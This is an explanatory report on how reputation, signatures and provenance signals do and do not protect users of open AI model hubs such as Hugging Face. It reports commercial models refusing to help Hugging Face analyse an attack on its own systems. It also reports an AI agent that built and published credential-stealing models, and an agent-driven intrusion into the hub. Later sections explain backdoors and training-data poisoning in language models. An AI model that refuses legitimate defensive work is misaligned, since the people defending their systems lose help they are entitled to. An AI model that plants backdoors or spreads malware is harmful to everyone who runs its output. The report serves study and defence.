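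The honesty condition suggests how much credit ratings and testing each deserve for keeping sellers honest. In the earlier example, cheating stopped being profitable once the chance of discovery reached about 28%. If customers detect an adulterant only 5% of the time, cheating remains profitable. If volunteers also test a random third of all batches and never miss the adulterant, the chance of discovery rises to about 37%, and the seller stays honest. The whole penalty is still the loss of reputation, but without testing it is too unlikely to deter the seller. When customers can detect the fault themselves, as with an empty envelope, ratings deserve much more of the credit.

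Defenders of reputation systems can also fairly argue that the police helped cause some of these failures. Each time police close a market, the operators of the others have less reason to plan for the long term, which may be why Abacus collapsed. The threat of arrest also discouraged customers from using the safer form of escrow. Without police pressure, there would probably be fewer exit scams, but Shamo's customers still wouldn't have known how much fentanyl was in each tablet.

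## Downloads, likes and trending lists on model hubs

Popular models on Hugging Face tend to have longer model cards. Wu and colleagues ranked 66,909 models by downloads and again by likes, comparing the top tenth with the bottom four-fifths each time. The cards of the most downloaded models had a median length of 451 words, against 234 in the lower group. For likes, the medians were 483 and 240. Popular models' cards also had more code examples and more links to papers and published code.

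Wu and colleagues then trained a statistical model to tell the two groups apart from features of the card, the files and the page. Given one popular and one unpopular model, it picked out the popular one about 86% of the time for downloads and 85% for likes. Card length contributed more than any other feature. A longer card may not make a model popular, since a company with a famous model probably also has people to write good documentation, but anybody can copy a good card.

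### Popularity and quality

None of the 31 features that Wu and colleagues collected measures whether a model is safe. The closest is whether the publisher used safetensors, a file format designed to avoid the risk that loading a pickle file will run malicious code. Heavily downloaded models were slightly more likely to be in this format, but the association was barely large enough to count as small (0.107 on a scale from 0 to 1, where "small" begins at 0.1). The association with likes was negligible. The researchers also checked 18 popular model cards for passages on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse and found them in 12, but they didn't check any unpopular cards.

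A model's popularity is some evidence of its capability. In *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories*, Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen (2026) tested more than 2,000 models from four families. The models in each family descend from one original and need the same computing power to run. Averaged over several benchmarks, the best of the popular official versions beat a randomly chosen family member by 11 to 18 percentage points. Many of the other uploads were poor or broken, and users who took the popular choice avoided them.

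The most popular model was rarely the best one. In the Llama family, a model that few people had downloaded scored 96.0% on a mathematics test, against 83.2% for the popular version. More than 90% of these overlooked models had no documentation of what they were good at. The highest of several hundred scores will partly reflect luck, so some of the smaller gains that Kahana and colleagues report, of a point or two, may not be real. A gain of nearly 13 points is too large to be luck, although a model trained on similar questions could have an unfair advantage.

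Capability is mostly an experience quality, because users can see whether a model solves their problems. Popularity roughly tracks it, as the theory would predict. There is less evidence that users reward qualities they can't see. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki et al., 2025) found that the share of downloads going to models with public training data fell from about 79% in 2022 to about 39% in 2025. Public training data gives outsiders one place to look for the origin of a hidden fault. Users may still care about this, but the most capable models may have come from developers who didn't release their data.

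These studies don't compare popularity with any test of file safety, behaviour safety or misuse safety. The darknet research has a similar gap, as nobody has systematically matched sellers' ratings to laboratory results.

### Who is there to notice a fault

Most models have few users who could discover a problem. Longpre and colleagues analysed Hugging Face's logs from June 2020 to August 2025, counting at most one download of a model per user per day. They found that 2,875 of about 1.88 million models received 49.6% of all downloads. Hugging Face (2026) later attributed the same 49.6% to the 200 most downloaded models. This looks like a misreading, because the researchers had taken the top 200 in each of 265 weeks, which came to 2,875 different models.

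A later report by Hugging Face covers the first seven months of 2026. According to a summary on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5% of repositories accounted for 99.2% of downloads. If each user has one chance in a thousand of noticing and reporting a fault, as in the earlier example, 200 users have only an 18% chance of producing even one report, and the chance is lower for most models on the hub.

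The most popular models get far more downloads, but not necessarily from people. Friedman, in *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, examined the 3,000 most downloaded models on 9 July 2026. The top ten had about a quarter of the downloads in that group. The most downloaded, a small model called all-MiniLM-L6-v2, had 255.4 million, or about 14 for every registered user of the hub. Software must be making most of these requests. Longpre and colleagues give the example of vLLM, a program for running models. Its developers' automated tests download one small, old model that hardly anybody uses.

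*The ATOM Report* (2026) explains that automated traffic inflates download counts, especially for small models. It also explains that counts can understate use, because a company can download a model once, copy it to its own servers and serve any number of customers from there, while the hub records one download. Even so, the report finds that download counts agree closely with the other available data on usage. They are therefore a reasonable guide to which models are in use, but a download doesn't show that anyone has checked the model for faults, since it may come from a company's server that loads the model every night.

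Many users also download models from someone other than the organisation that trained them. Longpre and colleagues found that three groups accounted for over 22% of the downloads of models created in the year to August 2025. These groups repackage other developers' models to run more efficiently or on ordinary computers. Someone who downloads a repackaged model is relying on one organisation's reputation for the training and another's for the file. If something goes wrong, it may be unclear which of them to blame.

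Users who find a fault can describe it on the model's discussion page. In *When Models Meet Users*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) read 662 discussion threads about 38 well-known models and sorted them by topic, counting some threads under several topics. Problems with access and licences came up in 137 threads, problems with getting a model to run in 121, and bias and content moderation in four. The main list of topics had no category for security.

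This is weak evidence that users ignore security, because nearly all of the 38 models came from established developers and there may have been no security problems to report. The researchers also left out models whose discussions were mostly political. But the threads do suggest that a typical community report is about a model that won't load or an access request that nobody has answered.

### The fake Privacy Filter

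In May 2026, an account called Open-OSS published what appeared to be Privacy Filter, a model from OpenAI. Its model card copied OpenAI's almost word for word and linked to OpenAI's real documentation. The main difference was an instruction to run a program that came with the files. On Windows, the program installed software that stole saved passwords, login sessions and cryptocurrency wallets.

On 7 May, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer found malicious code in a fake repository on Hugging Face. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the repository had reached first place on the trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer reported it to Hugging Face's security team, who agreed that it broke the hub's terms of service and removed it.

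HiddenLayer concluded that the numbers were almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that had liked the model, 504 had names made up of a first name, a surname and three digits, and another 153 had names made up of an adjective, a noun and four digits. Some of these 657 accounts may belong to real people who accepted a suggested username, but it is unlikely that 98% of the people who genuinely liked a model would choose names this way.

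The downloads look just as suspicious. They average nearly four a second for 18 hours, for a release from an unknown account. But a visitor to the page would have seen only the totals. The thorough card, high download count, hundreds of likes and top position on the trending list were all consistent with a successful new model. The clearest warning was the account name, which showed that the publisher wasn't OpenAI.

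The trending list probably did the most damage, because fake activity put the model at the top, where real people browsing for something new saw it. Nobody knows how many of them ran the program, because the fake downloads obscure the real count. HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run it on Windows to treat the computer as fully compromised and preferably wipe it.

Some of the accounts also followed another publisher, who had uploaded six models containing a nearly identical malicious program on 24 April. Most of the models had names similar to those of well-known models, and one was labelled uncensored. The same attacker probably ran both publishers' accounts and, if so, had been at work for about two weeks. Even then, the fake Privacy Filter reached the top of the hub in less than a day, while Tony76 traded on Silk Road for three months before becoming its most popular seller.

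The security company that examined the files and the platform that acted on its report deserve the credit for removing the fake in less than a day, after the reputation system had recommended it to everyone. A defender of hubs could still point out that the removal was quick compared with the heroin case, where the seller whose product contained a fentanyl-type drug had kept an excellent score over hundreds of deliveries.

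### What a fake like costs

Wu and colleagues point out that a like requires only a logged-in account. An attacker therefore has to pay to open accounts in bulk, but not for the likes themselves. By contrast, a darknet seller who faked a positive review of a $9 item lost about 45 cents in commission each time, so 667 fake reviews would have cost about $300.

One account can also like any number of models. Suppose an account costs 50 cents to open and is used to like 100 models before the hub closes it. Each like then costs half a cent, and 667 likes cost a little over $3. The 50-cent figure is invented, but an account would have to cost 90 times as much before a like cost as much as the darknet review. A darknet seller can't spread the cost this way, because the market takes its commission on every sale.

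Likes have one advantage over star ratings. Users can't dislike a model, so an attacker can't sabotage an honest newcomer with a batch of one-star reviews. On a darknet market, such a batch might have cost about $150.

Hugging Face could discount likes from new accounts or from accounts with suspicious names. This would have caught the 657, but the next attacker could choose better names or let the accounts age first. Friedman and Resnick's proposal of one certified pseudonym per person would be a more lasting solution, because it would limit each person to one like per model. But it would require millions of users to prove their identity for a feature that most of them rarely or never use.

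### Copied models and automated users

Unlike the fake Privacy Filter, which needed human visitors, another attack in the autumn of 2026 seems to have relied on machines. The Russian journalist Antipov (2026) reports in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* that the company Pluto Security traced 31 malicious repositories to seven accounts. The publisher passed them off as small test versions of Qwen2, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The repositories had more than 32,000 downloads in total, 28,412 of them from a single repository.

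That repository contained no AI model. It installed software that mined cryptocurrency for the attacker on the victim's server. Anyone who had asked the supposed model a question would have realised that something was wrong, and reputation systems are supposed to handle such easily detected faults well. But engineers use small test models to check that a system can load a model, and they may never read an answer. Some of the downloads may also have been fake, and Pluto Security cautions that the download count doesn't equal the number of infected servers.

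Hugging Face's automatic checks, including those by the security companies Protect AI and JFrog, did not flag the repositories. Pluto Security discovered the first group because the attacker had accidentally left backup files in a test account. After complaints, Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese hub, removed the accounts. Within days, 19 new repositories appeared.

Pluto Security estimates that the attacker's main cryptocurrency wallet received about $5,000, or roughly 16 cents per download. The gain was small, but the accounts had no reputation to lose, and the attacker was publishing again within days, apparently with almost no loss. On a darknet market, having to start again without ratings would have cost the average seller almost $5,000, cancelling most of the gain.

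Automation may make new identities even easier to create. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes an AI agent, discovered by JFrog in November, that created and published models that stole login details. Its first model, which it passed off as a version of Llama, exposed its operator's passwords. Five hours later, the same account, now renamed, published a second malicious model, and the hub showed no warning about it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

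### How common malicious models are

*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, by the security researcher Düzgün (2026), reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the hub on 26 November 2026. The scan found five malicious models from two publishers. These models had 2,428 downloads by the next day. The title calls the downloads "victims", but Düzgün explains in the text that the number of affected users may be lower.

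Five malicious models in 3.27 million is about one in 650,000. But all five were in GGUF, a format popular with people who run language models on their own computers, and Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports that only 226,310 of the repositories contained GGUF files. Among those, the rate is about one in 45,000, which is still low enough that a person who picks a model at random has little to fear from this type of attack.

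People don't pick models at random, though, and attackers choose names that people are likely to search for. The scan also looked for particular kinds of hidden content, which don't include the kind of code in the copied Qwen2 models. A scan of model files also might not count pages that only send visitors elsewhere. In early December, Fadilpašić (2026), in *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages*, reported thousands of pages that steered users toward malware.

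A scan on a single day also misses every malicious model that the hub has already removed. If five are online at any time and each stays up for five days on average, about one new one must appear every day, or 365 a year. If the average is one day, as with the fake Privacy Filter, about five must appear every day, or more than 1,800 a year. A single scan would find five in either case, so researchers would have to repeat it daily to tell which is true.

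The answer also depends on what counts as malicious. Protect AI's scans up to April 2025 flagged 3.7% of repositories, about 24,000 times the share that Düzgün found. Protect AI counted anything suspicious, and many of the flagged publishers were probably careless rather than hostile. Neither scan can detect harmful behaviour hidden in a model's weights, so both figures provide little evidence about how safely models behave.

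One of the two publishers in Düzgün's scan also changed the product after release. The publisher uploaded two uncensored models on 22 and 24 November, each with an inactive malicious program hidden in the file, and on 26 November altered both models so that they would ask users to start the program. A user who tried one of the models on 25 November and clicked like would have been honestly rating a model that behaved normally, and the like would have stayed on the page after the change. Star ratings for drug sellers have the same weakness when a seller switches batches, but the seller has to send out new parcels, whereas an update on a hub can reach everyone who downloads the model from then on.

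Hugging Face disabled the five models after the report came out, according to Faisal, but one copy was still available on Ollama, another service for distributing models.

### Uncensored models

Attackers may favor uncensored models as bait because many people want them and established developers rarely supply them. Users who want one usually have to trust an account they have never heard of. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported more than 6,000 such models on Hugging Face, up from about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 in July 2026. That is about 0.2% of the hub's models, but the count includes only models that their publishers labelled "uncensored" or something similar.

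A good reputation can increase the danger from models that rarely refuse harmful requests. One publisher advertises that its model refuses only 7.5% of them. A user who finds that the model works as promised and clicks "like" gives accurate feedback that helps others find it. More honest likes or better-informed users wouldn't solve this, because the count leaves out the people who might be harmed. Accurate ratings of nitazene sellers on darknet markets present the same problem.

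Decisions about such models therefore fall to the hub's staff. Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt computer systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. In early October 2026, the company removed a model that its publisher had explicitly marketed for cyberattacks. But in November, Stokel-Walker found that the same publisher still offered other models without safeguards on the hub, and that other accounts still offered models with descriptions that mentioned offensive hacking. Hugging Face didn't answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

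A rule about what a model was *designed* for is hard to apply when the publisher's description may be the only evidence of purpose. A model with its refusals removed will help with many kinds of request, some harmful and some not. A publisher might then comply with the policy by deleting the word "offensive" from the page, without changing the model.

Critics think the hub should do more. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but told Stokel-Walker that offering the results to everyone is a different matter. The models involved are also becoming more capable. Anthropic tested a recent open-weight model whose altered versions were on the hub, and found that it wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, the model complied with every harmful request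 once its safeguards were gone.

People who make or use uncensored models reply that most of the requests models refuse aren't criminal. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed a tool for removing refusals, calls the safeguards "censorship" and says removing them turns a model into "an answering machine". Andrew Arditi, whose research helped make the technique possible, described feeling "a bit torn" to Stokel-Walker.

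An incident at Hugging Face in July 2026 supports the defenders. While investigating an attack on its own systems, the company asked commercial AI models to help analyse its records, but their safeguards blocked the requests. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) and *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) both report that it then turned to an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Someone investigating an attack may ask much the same questions as an attacker, and a model can't easily distinguish the two.

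Hugging Face used a model from an established developer, and neither report describes it as an uncensored version. The case is therefore better evidence that some commercial safeguards are too strict than that the public needs thousands of models without any safeguards. It does show that honest users would also lose something if a hub deleted every model capable of discussing an attack.

### An attack on the hub itself

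The July attack also exposed a risk to the signals. According to a Hugging Face statement reported by SiliconANGLE, an attacker using an autonomous AI agent accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials used by the company's services. Transformer's coverage links the attack to OpenAI. Hugging Face says it cut off the attacker and strengthened its defences.

Hugging Face keeps every download count, like and ranking on its own systems. An intruder with the right credentials could put a model at the top of the trending list without 657 fake accounts, and might even be able to replace a file under a trusted publisher's name. The access that Hugging Face described was much more limited, but visitors to a model's page still have to assume that the hub's records are intact, much as darknet customers have to assume that the market's operators will return their deposits.

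Hugging Face is in a better position to earn that trust than an anonymous operator. It has a legal identity and a buyer willing to pay $12.93 billion for it, and it disclosed a breach that it had a good deal to lose by hiding. None of this prevents credential theft, though. Users who worry that a file has been replaced can compare its fingerprint with one the publisher has posted elsewhere, or check a digital signature if one exists, but they have no independent record of likes or downloads to compare with the hub's.

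## Signatures, verified publishers and other provenance signals

Comparing fingerprints shows whether two files are identical, but users still need to know whose fingerprint to trust. A digital signature links the fingerprint to an identity. It is one of several provenance signals, which are evidence of who made a file, what they made it from and whether anyone has altered it since.

### How to check a signed model

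*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format for signing models. Publishers who use it with Sigstore, a signing service, don't have to guard a permanent secret key. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes the four-step process.

1. *Hashing.* The publisher's software computes a fingerprint, or hash, of every file in the release and lists the hashes in a manifest. Changing any file would change its hash.

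2. *Signing.* The publisher logs in with an existing account, such as a work email account. Sigstore issues a certificate that ties this identity to a key and is valid just long enough to sign one model. The software then signs the manifest.

3. *Logging.* The signature and certificate go into a public log. A company can watch the log for signatures in its name, which makes it hard for a rogue employee to sign a model secretly.

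4. *Verification.* The user downloads the model and its signature, and tells the checking software whose signature to expect. The software recomputes the hashes, compares them with the manifest, and confirms that the signature is valid and comes from the expected identity.

Verification is only as reliable as the identity that the user enters. Anyone can sign a model. The account behind the fake Privacy Filter could have signed it, and the check would have succeeded for any user who expected that account's signature. The format also accepts self-signed certificates, which people can create in any name.

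A successful signature check proves that the files are the ones the named identity signed, but a publisher can sign a malicious file as easily as a clean one. *Establishing Provenance Before Coding* (2024) urges engineers to use only software components signed by their authors, but ends by warning that provenance "does not guarantee correctness nor security".

The signature also doesn't cover files that the publisher left out of the manifest. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack on releases where the publisher signs only some files, such as the weights. The attacker changes the templates, which format a user's message before the model receives it. Signing the whole release and checking the signature whenever the model runs would prevent this, but publishers on open hubs rarely do so because they expect to keep editing the templates.

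### Which publishers sign

Nvidia has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalog since March 2025, according to its announcement *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Their pages carry a "Signed" badge, which the announcement illustrates with a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. The signature shows that Nvidia published that copy, but does not verify that Meta trained the model.

IBM signs its Granite models, but *Granite trust, safety and security* still describes signing as "experimental". For versions up to 4.2, users check for an IBM email address through Sigstore. From version 5.0, they check a certificate chain and confirm that three 64-digit fingerprints match the ones on IBM's website. The instructions for the older models name one version of the checking tool but install another. These small obstacles inconvenience the few people who are willing to check.

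Hubs can make signing easier by doing it automatically. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment in which Kaggle signed each model during upload, using the identity of the uploader's account. PyPI, the main registry for Python software, took a similar approach in 2024. Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024) explains that publishers who already used PyPI's automated publishing system mostly didn't have to change anything to get signed records of where their releases came from.

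Hugging Face lets publishers choose whether to sign each change to a model's files, and very few have done so. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) examined 2.02 million changes made in 2023 and found that publishers had signed about 1,240. Hugging Face marked only 296 of those signatures as valid, or one for every 6,800 changes. The researchers couldn't find out why the rest failed, because the hub didn't publish the signers' keys. These figures predate the new signing format, so the share may be higher now.

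Maven Central, a registry for Java software, requires signatures, and 97.1% of its files had one in 2023. Only 72.9% of those signatures were valid, mostly because keys had expired or the researchers couldn't find them. Requiring signatures evidently gets publishers to sign, but not necessarily to maintain their keys. By contrast, the SolarWinds attack of 2020, one of the largest ever made through a software supplier, had no discernible effect on signing in any of the four registries studied.

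### Signed originals and unsigned copies

People who run a model on their own computer often use a quantized copy, which takes up less memory because its weights are rounded. The original developer's signature doesn't cover the copy. Whoever made the copy can sign it, but that signature only shows where the copy came from, not that it is faithful to the original.

An outsider could check a rounded copy of a model by repeating the rounding and comparing the results. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, looked at the 200 most downloaded repositories of GGUF models in August 2026, two of which contained no model weights. None of the other 198 recorded enough about the software used for an outsider to repeat the rounding from the record alone, although the original weights and other necessary data were available for 148 of them.

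Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce the most common type of 4-bit file from four repositories, but couldn't reproduce any using only the information on the model cards. When they added two settings that the cards left out, seven of eight files matched the published ones exactly. Those seven were therefore faithful copies, but an ordinary user had no practical way of knowing that.

Part of the solution is a single software setting, which made all the computers that Liu and Tsai tested produce the same file with almost no loss of quality. If publishers used this setting and recorded their other inputs, one volunteer could check a copy on behalf of all its users. The check would reveal whether somebody had tampered with a model while repackaging it, but not whether the original weights were faulty, because a faithful copy reproduces any fault.

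### Abandoned publisher names

Hugging Face's "Verified" badge confirms only an organisation's identity. It helps users who look for it avoid impostors, but it does not protect them from someone who has stolen the organisation's password.

Programs that download models automatically usually request them by publisher and model name, such as "AIOrg/Translator_v1", without checking badges. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that anyone could re-register the name of an organisation that had deleted its Hugging Face account. A stranger could then exploit the organisation's reputation by uploading a malicious model under the old name, which every program still requesting the original would download.

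If the original model disappears, its users get an error message until a stranger uploads a replacement. They get no such warning if the organisation first transferred the model to a new owner, for example after a merger, because Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one. Once a stranger registers the old name and recreates the model, the redirection stops and the same request retrieves the stranger's version.

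On Google's cloud service Vertex AI, Unit 42 found models whose publishers no longer existed on Hugging Face. It registered one of the names and uploaded a model containing a program that gave Unit 42 remote access to the environment where Vertex AI ran the model. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Thousands of open-source projects also referred to models whose publishers' names were free to register.

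Vertex AI showed a green check mark next to some models, which meant only that Google had verified they could run on the service. Users could easily have thought it meant the models were safe, much as practitioners in the survey by Digregorio and colleagues trusted the security labels. Unit 42 reported the problem in February 2025, and Google now checks daily for models whose publishers are gone and prevents users from deploying them.

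A signature check would have caught the replacement if the original publisher had signed the model with a company email address and the user's software had required that address. The stranger could have signed the new files, but not with that identity. But after a merger, the check would also have rejected legitimate updates from the new owner until users changed the identity they expected.

The identity must also be one that a stranger can't take over. In the Kaggle experiment, the identity was the uploader's account on the hub. If the certificate gives only the account's name, a stranger who re-registers that name can produce a matching signature, so the certificate should also include a permanent account number. Nesbitt (2026) reports a similar weakness in npm, the main registry for JavaScript software, in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*. npm tied its trusted publisher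 settings to a project's name instead of its permanent ID, and tightened its rules after researchers pointed this out. Email addresses have the same problem if a company closes and someone else buys its domain.

Unit 42 recommends a simpler protection, pinning the version. The user's program then requests one particular version by its hash instead of the latest one. A stranger's replacement wouldn't include that version, so the download would fail. This works even if the publisher has never signed anything. But a program that always requests the same version misses later fixes. Pinning also doesn't help a user who chose a bad version to begin with, because a hash can show that the bytes haven't changed but not "whether they were ever the right bytes" (Nesbitt, 2026, *Signing is for the bad days*).

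### Bills of materials and ancestry

A bill of materials for AI is a machine-readable list of what went into a model. It covers models, datasets, code, hardware, data processing and governance, according to IBM Research's *Toward a transparent supply chain for AI*. If a dataset turns out to be contaminated, a company with complete lists can quickly find which of its models used it.

Few bills of materials for open models would be complete. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, used an automatic tool to generate them for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads, about 3% of the hub. The format's required fields were always complete, but many bills lacked information on the model's limitations and safety risks. The tool took its information from each model's page and files, so these gaps mostly reflect what publishers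 left out.

A bill of materials is also only a set of claims. Sharif, in a draft specification for tracking AI models, points out that the two main formats record a model's ancestry without cryptographic verification. Publishers can sign a bill of materials, which makes it harder to deny having written it, but its contents can still be false. When a publisher on Hugging Face names the model that a new one is based on, that claim can also be false.

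Researchers have therefore tried to infer a model's ancestry from its behaviour. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, compare the outputs of two models. Further training usually leaves many of a model's outputs similar to its parent's, so if two models agree much more often than unrelated models do, one probably derives from the other. In tests on more than 600 models, 90% to 95% of the pairs the method identified as related were related (its precision), and it found 80% to 90% of all related pairs (its recall).

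Precision could be much lower in a search of a whole hub. Suppose a test set contains 100 models derived from a certain parent and 100 unrelated ones, and the method has 90% precision and 80% recall. It finds 80 of the derived models and wrongly flags about nine of the unrelated ones. Now suppose the parent has a dangerous fault, and an investigator searches 1,000 models, of which only ten derive from it. At the same error rates, the method finds eight of the ten but also flags about 88 unrelated models, so only about one flagged model in twelve is a real descendant. That is still useful for deciding which models to examine first, but it isn't enough to justify removing any of them.

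The models in these tests had at most 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest open models. The tests are also less reliable when someone is trying to defeat them. *Stemma* (2026) presents a newer method that can test a model through a chat interface without access to its weights, but it assumes that nobody has adapted the model to evade the test. A publisher who wants to hide a model's origin has good reason to adapt it in this way. Even a correct result shows only that two models are related, and further training may have removed the parent's fault or added a new one.

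### XZ Utils

Most versions of Linux include XZ Utils, a set of compression tools that a volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained largely alone for years. In late 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan began contributing useful improvements. Other accounts, possibly run by the same people, complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to share the work. By 2023, Jia Tan was publishing official releases.

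Two of Jia Tan's releases, in February and March 2024, contained a backdoor that would have let its owner run commands on many of the affected computers over the internet. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered it after noticing that remote logins took about half a second longer than usual. He published the finding on 29 March, before the releases had spread much beyond test versions of Linux.

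Jia Tan's signatures on the releases were valid, so anyone who checked them would have correctly concluded that the releases came from the same person who had been contributing good work for more than two years. The seller Tony76 had used a good reputation in much the same way on Silk Road.

Comparing the release with a rebuild from its public source code might have helped. It would have revealed the script that activated the backdoor, which was in the release files but not in the public code. But the rest of the backdoor was in the public code, hidden in test files that a reviewer couldn't simply read, and Jia Tan had the authority to add the script there too. Reviewers can't read a model's weights either, which makes hidden behaviour even harder to find.

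Because Jia Tan had used a consistent identity, developers could afterwards find and review everything contributed under that name, including to other projects. But nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was, and the people responsible could have started again under another name the next day.

### What provenance adds to reputation

Reputation needs provenance because users can't punish a publisher for a fault they can't trace. In the honesty condition, the chance that cheating damages a publisher's name is the chance that users notice the fault multiplied by the chance that they trace it to the right publisher. If users notice 60% of faults and can trace 40% of those, the combined chance is 24%. With a good name worth 720, as in the earlier example, the expected loss from cheating is 173, so a publisher who gains 200 by cheating still profits. If signatures and ancestry records let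 users trace 95% of the faults they notice, the expected loss rises to 410 and the same cheating is no longer profitable.

Tracing can't make up for low detection. If users notice only 5% of faults, the expected loss is at most 36, even if they can trace every one.

Signatures also make a good name more valuable by making it harder for impostors to use. They could let publishers take their reputation from one hub to another, much as darknet sellers did with their encryption keys. A little evidence suggests that users favour models with a clear identity. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that the few Hugging Face models with a DOI, a permanent identifier like those used for scientific papers, received 29 times as many downloads as those without. But publishers of successful models may be more likely to register a DOI.

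Provenance records can help investigators trace an attack. In December 2024, attackers published several malicious versions of Ultralytics' popular image-recognition software on PyPI. According to Nesbitt's survey of registries, the first versions came through the project's own automated release process and had valid attestations, which are signed records of a release's origin. Attackers uploaded a later batch with a leaked access token, and those versions had no attestations. This difference helped investigators work out how each version had been published, but the valid attestations would have reassured anyone who checked the first batch.

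### Who verifies

Nvidia's and IBM's instructions for checking their signatures include no figures on how many people do so. There is better evidence from ordinary software. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, found signed provenance for 51.4% of a sample of popular npm packages. The installation tool pnpm can refuse a release with weaker provenance than an earlier one, but users have to turn this check on in the version that Santos-Grueiro mainly tested. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public projects that had turned it on, and 37% of them made exceptions for particular releases.

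Making exceptions to the check was reasonable because it blocked the latest versions of 16 of the 1,000 most popular packages. A single genuine security fix, which a maintainer had published by hand, caused 14 of the 16 failures. Users who keep seeing false alarms will probably learn to ignore them.

The check would have flagged 17 of 41 malicious releases that attackers published with stolen credentials. It would have missed the other 24 because earlier releases of those packages had no provenance for comparison. It would also have missed all 119 malicious versions that attackers sent through projects' own trusted release processes.

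Refusing to install anything less than a day old would have kept out 36 of the 41, because somebody usually found and removed them within hours. The same rule would have protected users from the fake Privacy Filter, which was online for less than a day. Waiting requires no signature or knowledge of the publisher, but it works only if somebody else examines the files in the meantime.

Hubs could check signatures for everyone, as Kaggle did in its experiment, and show the result on the model's page. That would reach far more people than instructions for a command-line tool. But users would then rely on the hub, and an intruder who could replace a model's files might also be able to change that result. Companies with a lot to lose can still run the check themselves if the publisher has signed the model.

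## Experiments on finding hidden faults in model weights

A user who has checked a model's signature knows who published it, but not how it will behave. Much of its behaviour is an experience quality, since users soon notice if a model invents references or refuses harmless requests. But a backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a secret phrase, so its absence is a credence quality, which nearly everyone has to take on trust.

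Large numbers of users hardly help to find a hidden trigger. If the trigger is a nonsense phrase of five words, each from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10²⁰ possible phrases. A million users who each type 100,000 words will enter about 10¹¹ five-word sequences. Even if they typed words at random, the chance that any of them hit the trigger would be about one in a billion, so all of them could honestly recommend the model.

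Some triggers are much broader. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) mentions backdoors that respond to a sentence structure or writing style. These affect more people, so somebody is more likely to run into one. But that person also has to recognise the fault, which is hard if the model's code works but contains a security hole.

### Undetectable backdoors

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The model makes accurate decisions on applications the bank has set aside for testing. But the company has built in a backdoor, and it secretly sells applicants a tiny change to their details, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, that guarantees approval. The bank's tests miss the backdoor because genuine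 applications almost never contain the change that triggers it.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as does anyone who checks a signed model. The altered classifier misbehaves only on inputs that carry a valid signature, which nobody can produce without the secret key. Even a tester who can query both the original and altered versions can't find an input on which they differ in any practical amount of time.

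That guarantee holds only against testers who can't look inside the model. Anyone who downloads an open model can inspect its weights and might notice the machinery that checks for a signature. But for two simple kinds of model, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a backdoor can stay hidden even from someone with all the weights and the training data. The trainer runs the standard training method on unaltered data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. Detecting the backdoor would mean solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe no computer can solve in reasonable time. The problem involves lattices for one kind of model and finding a faint pattern in noise for the other.

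The stronger proof doesn't cover large language models, which have many layers and are much more complicated than the models in the proof. So it doesn't show that anyone could hide a backdoor this well in a chatbot. But if the assumptions are right, no practical scanner can be reliable for every kind of model. Nobody can prove as much about malware scanners just because they miss some files.

### How few poisoned documents are enough

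The bank's supplier was dishonest, but an honest publisher can also release a model with a backdoor. Developers train language models on text from the public web, where strangers can plant documents.

Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute measured how many poisoned documents an attacker needs to plant a hidden fault in a model (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers chose this harmless fault because they could measure it without further training.

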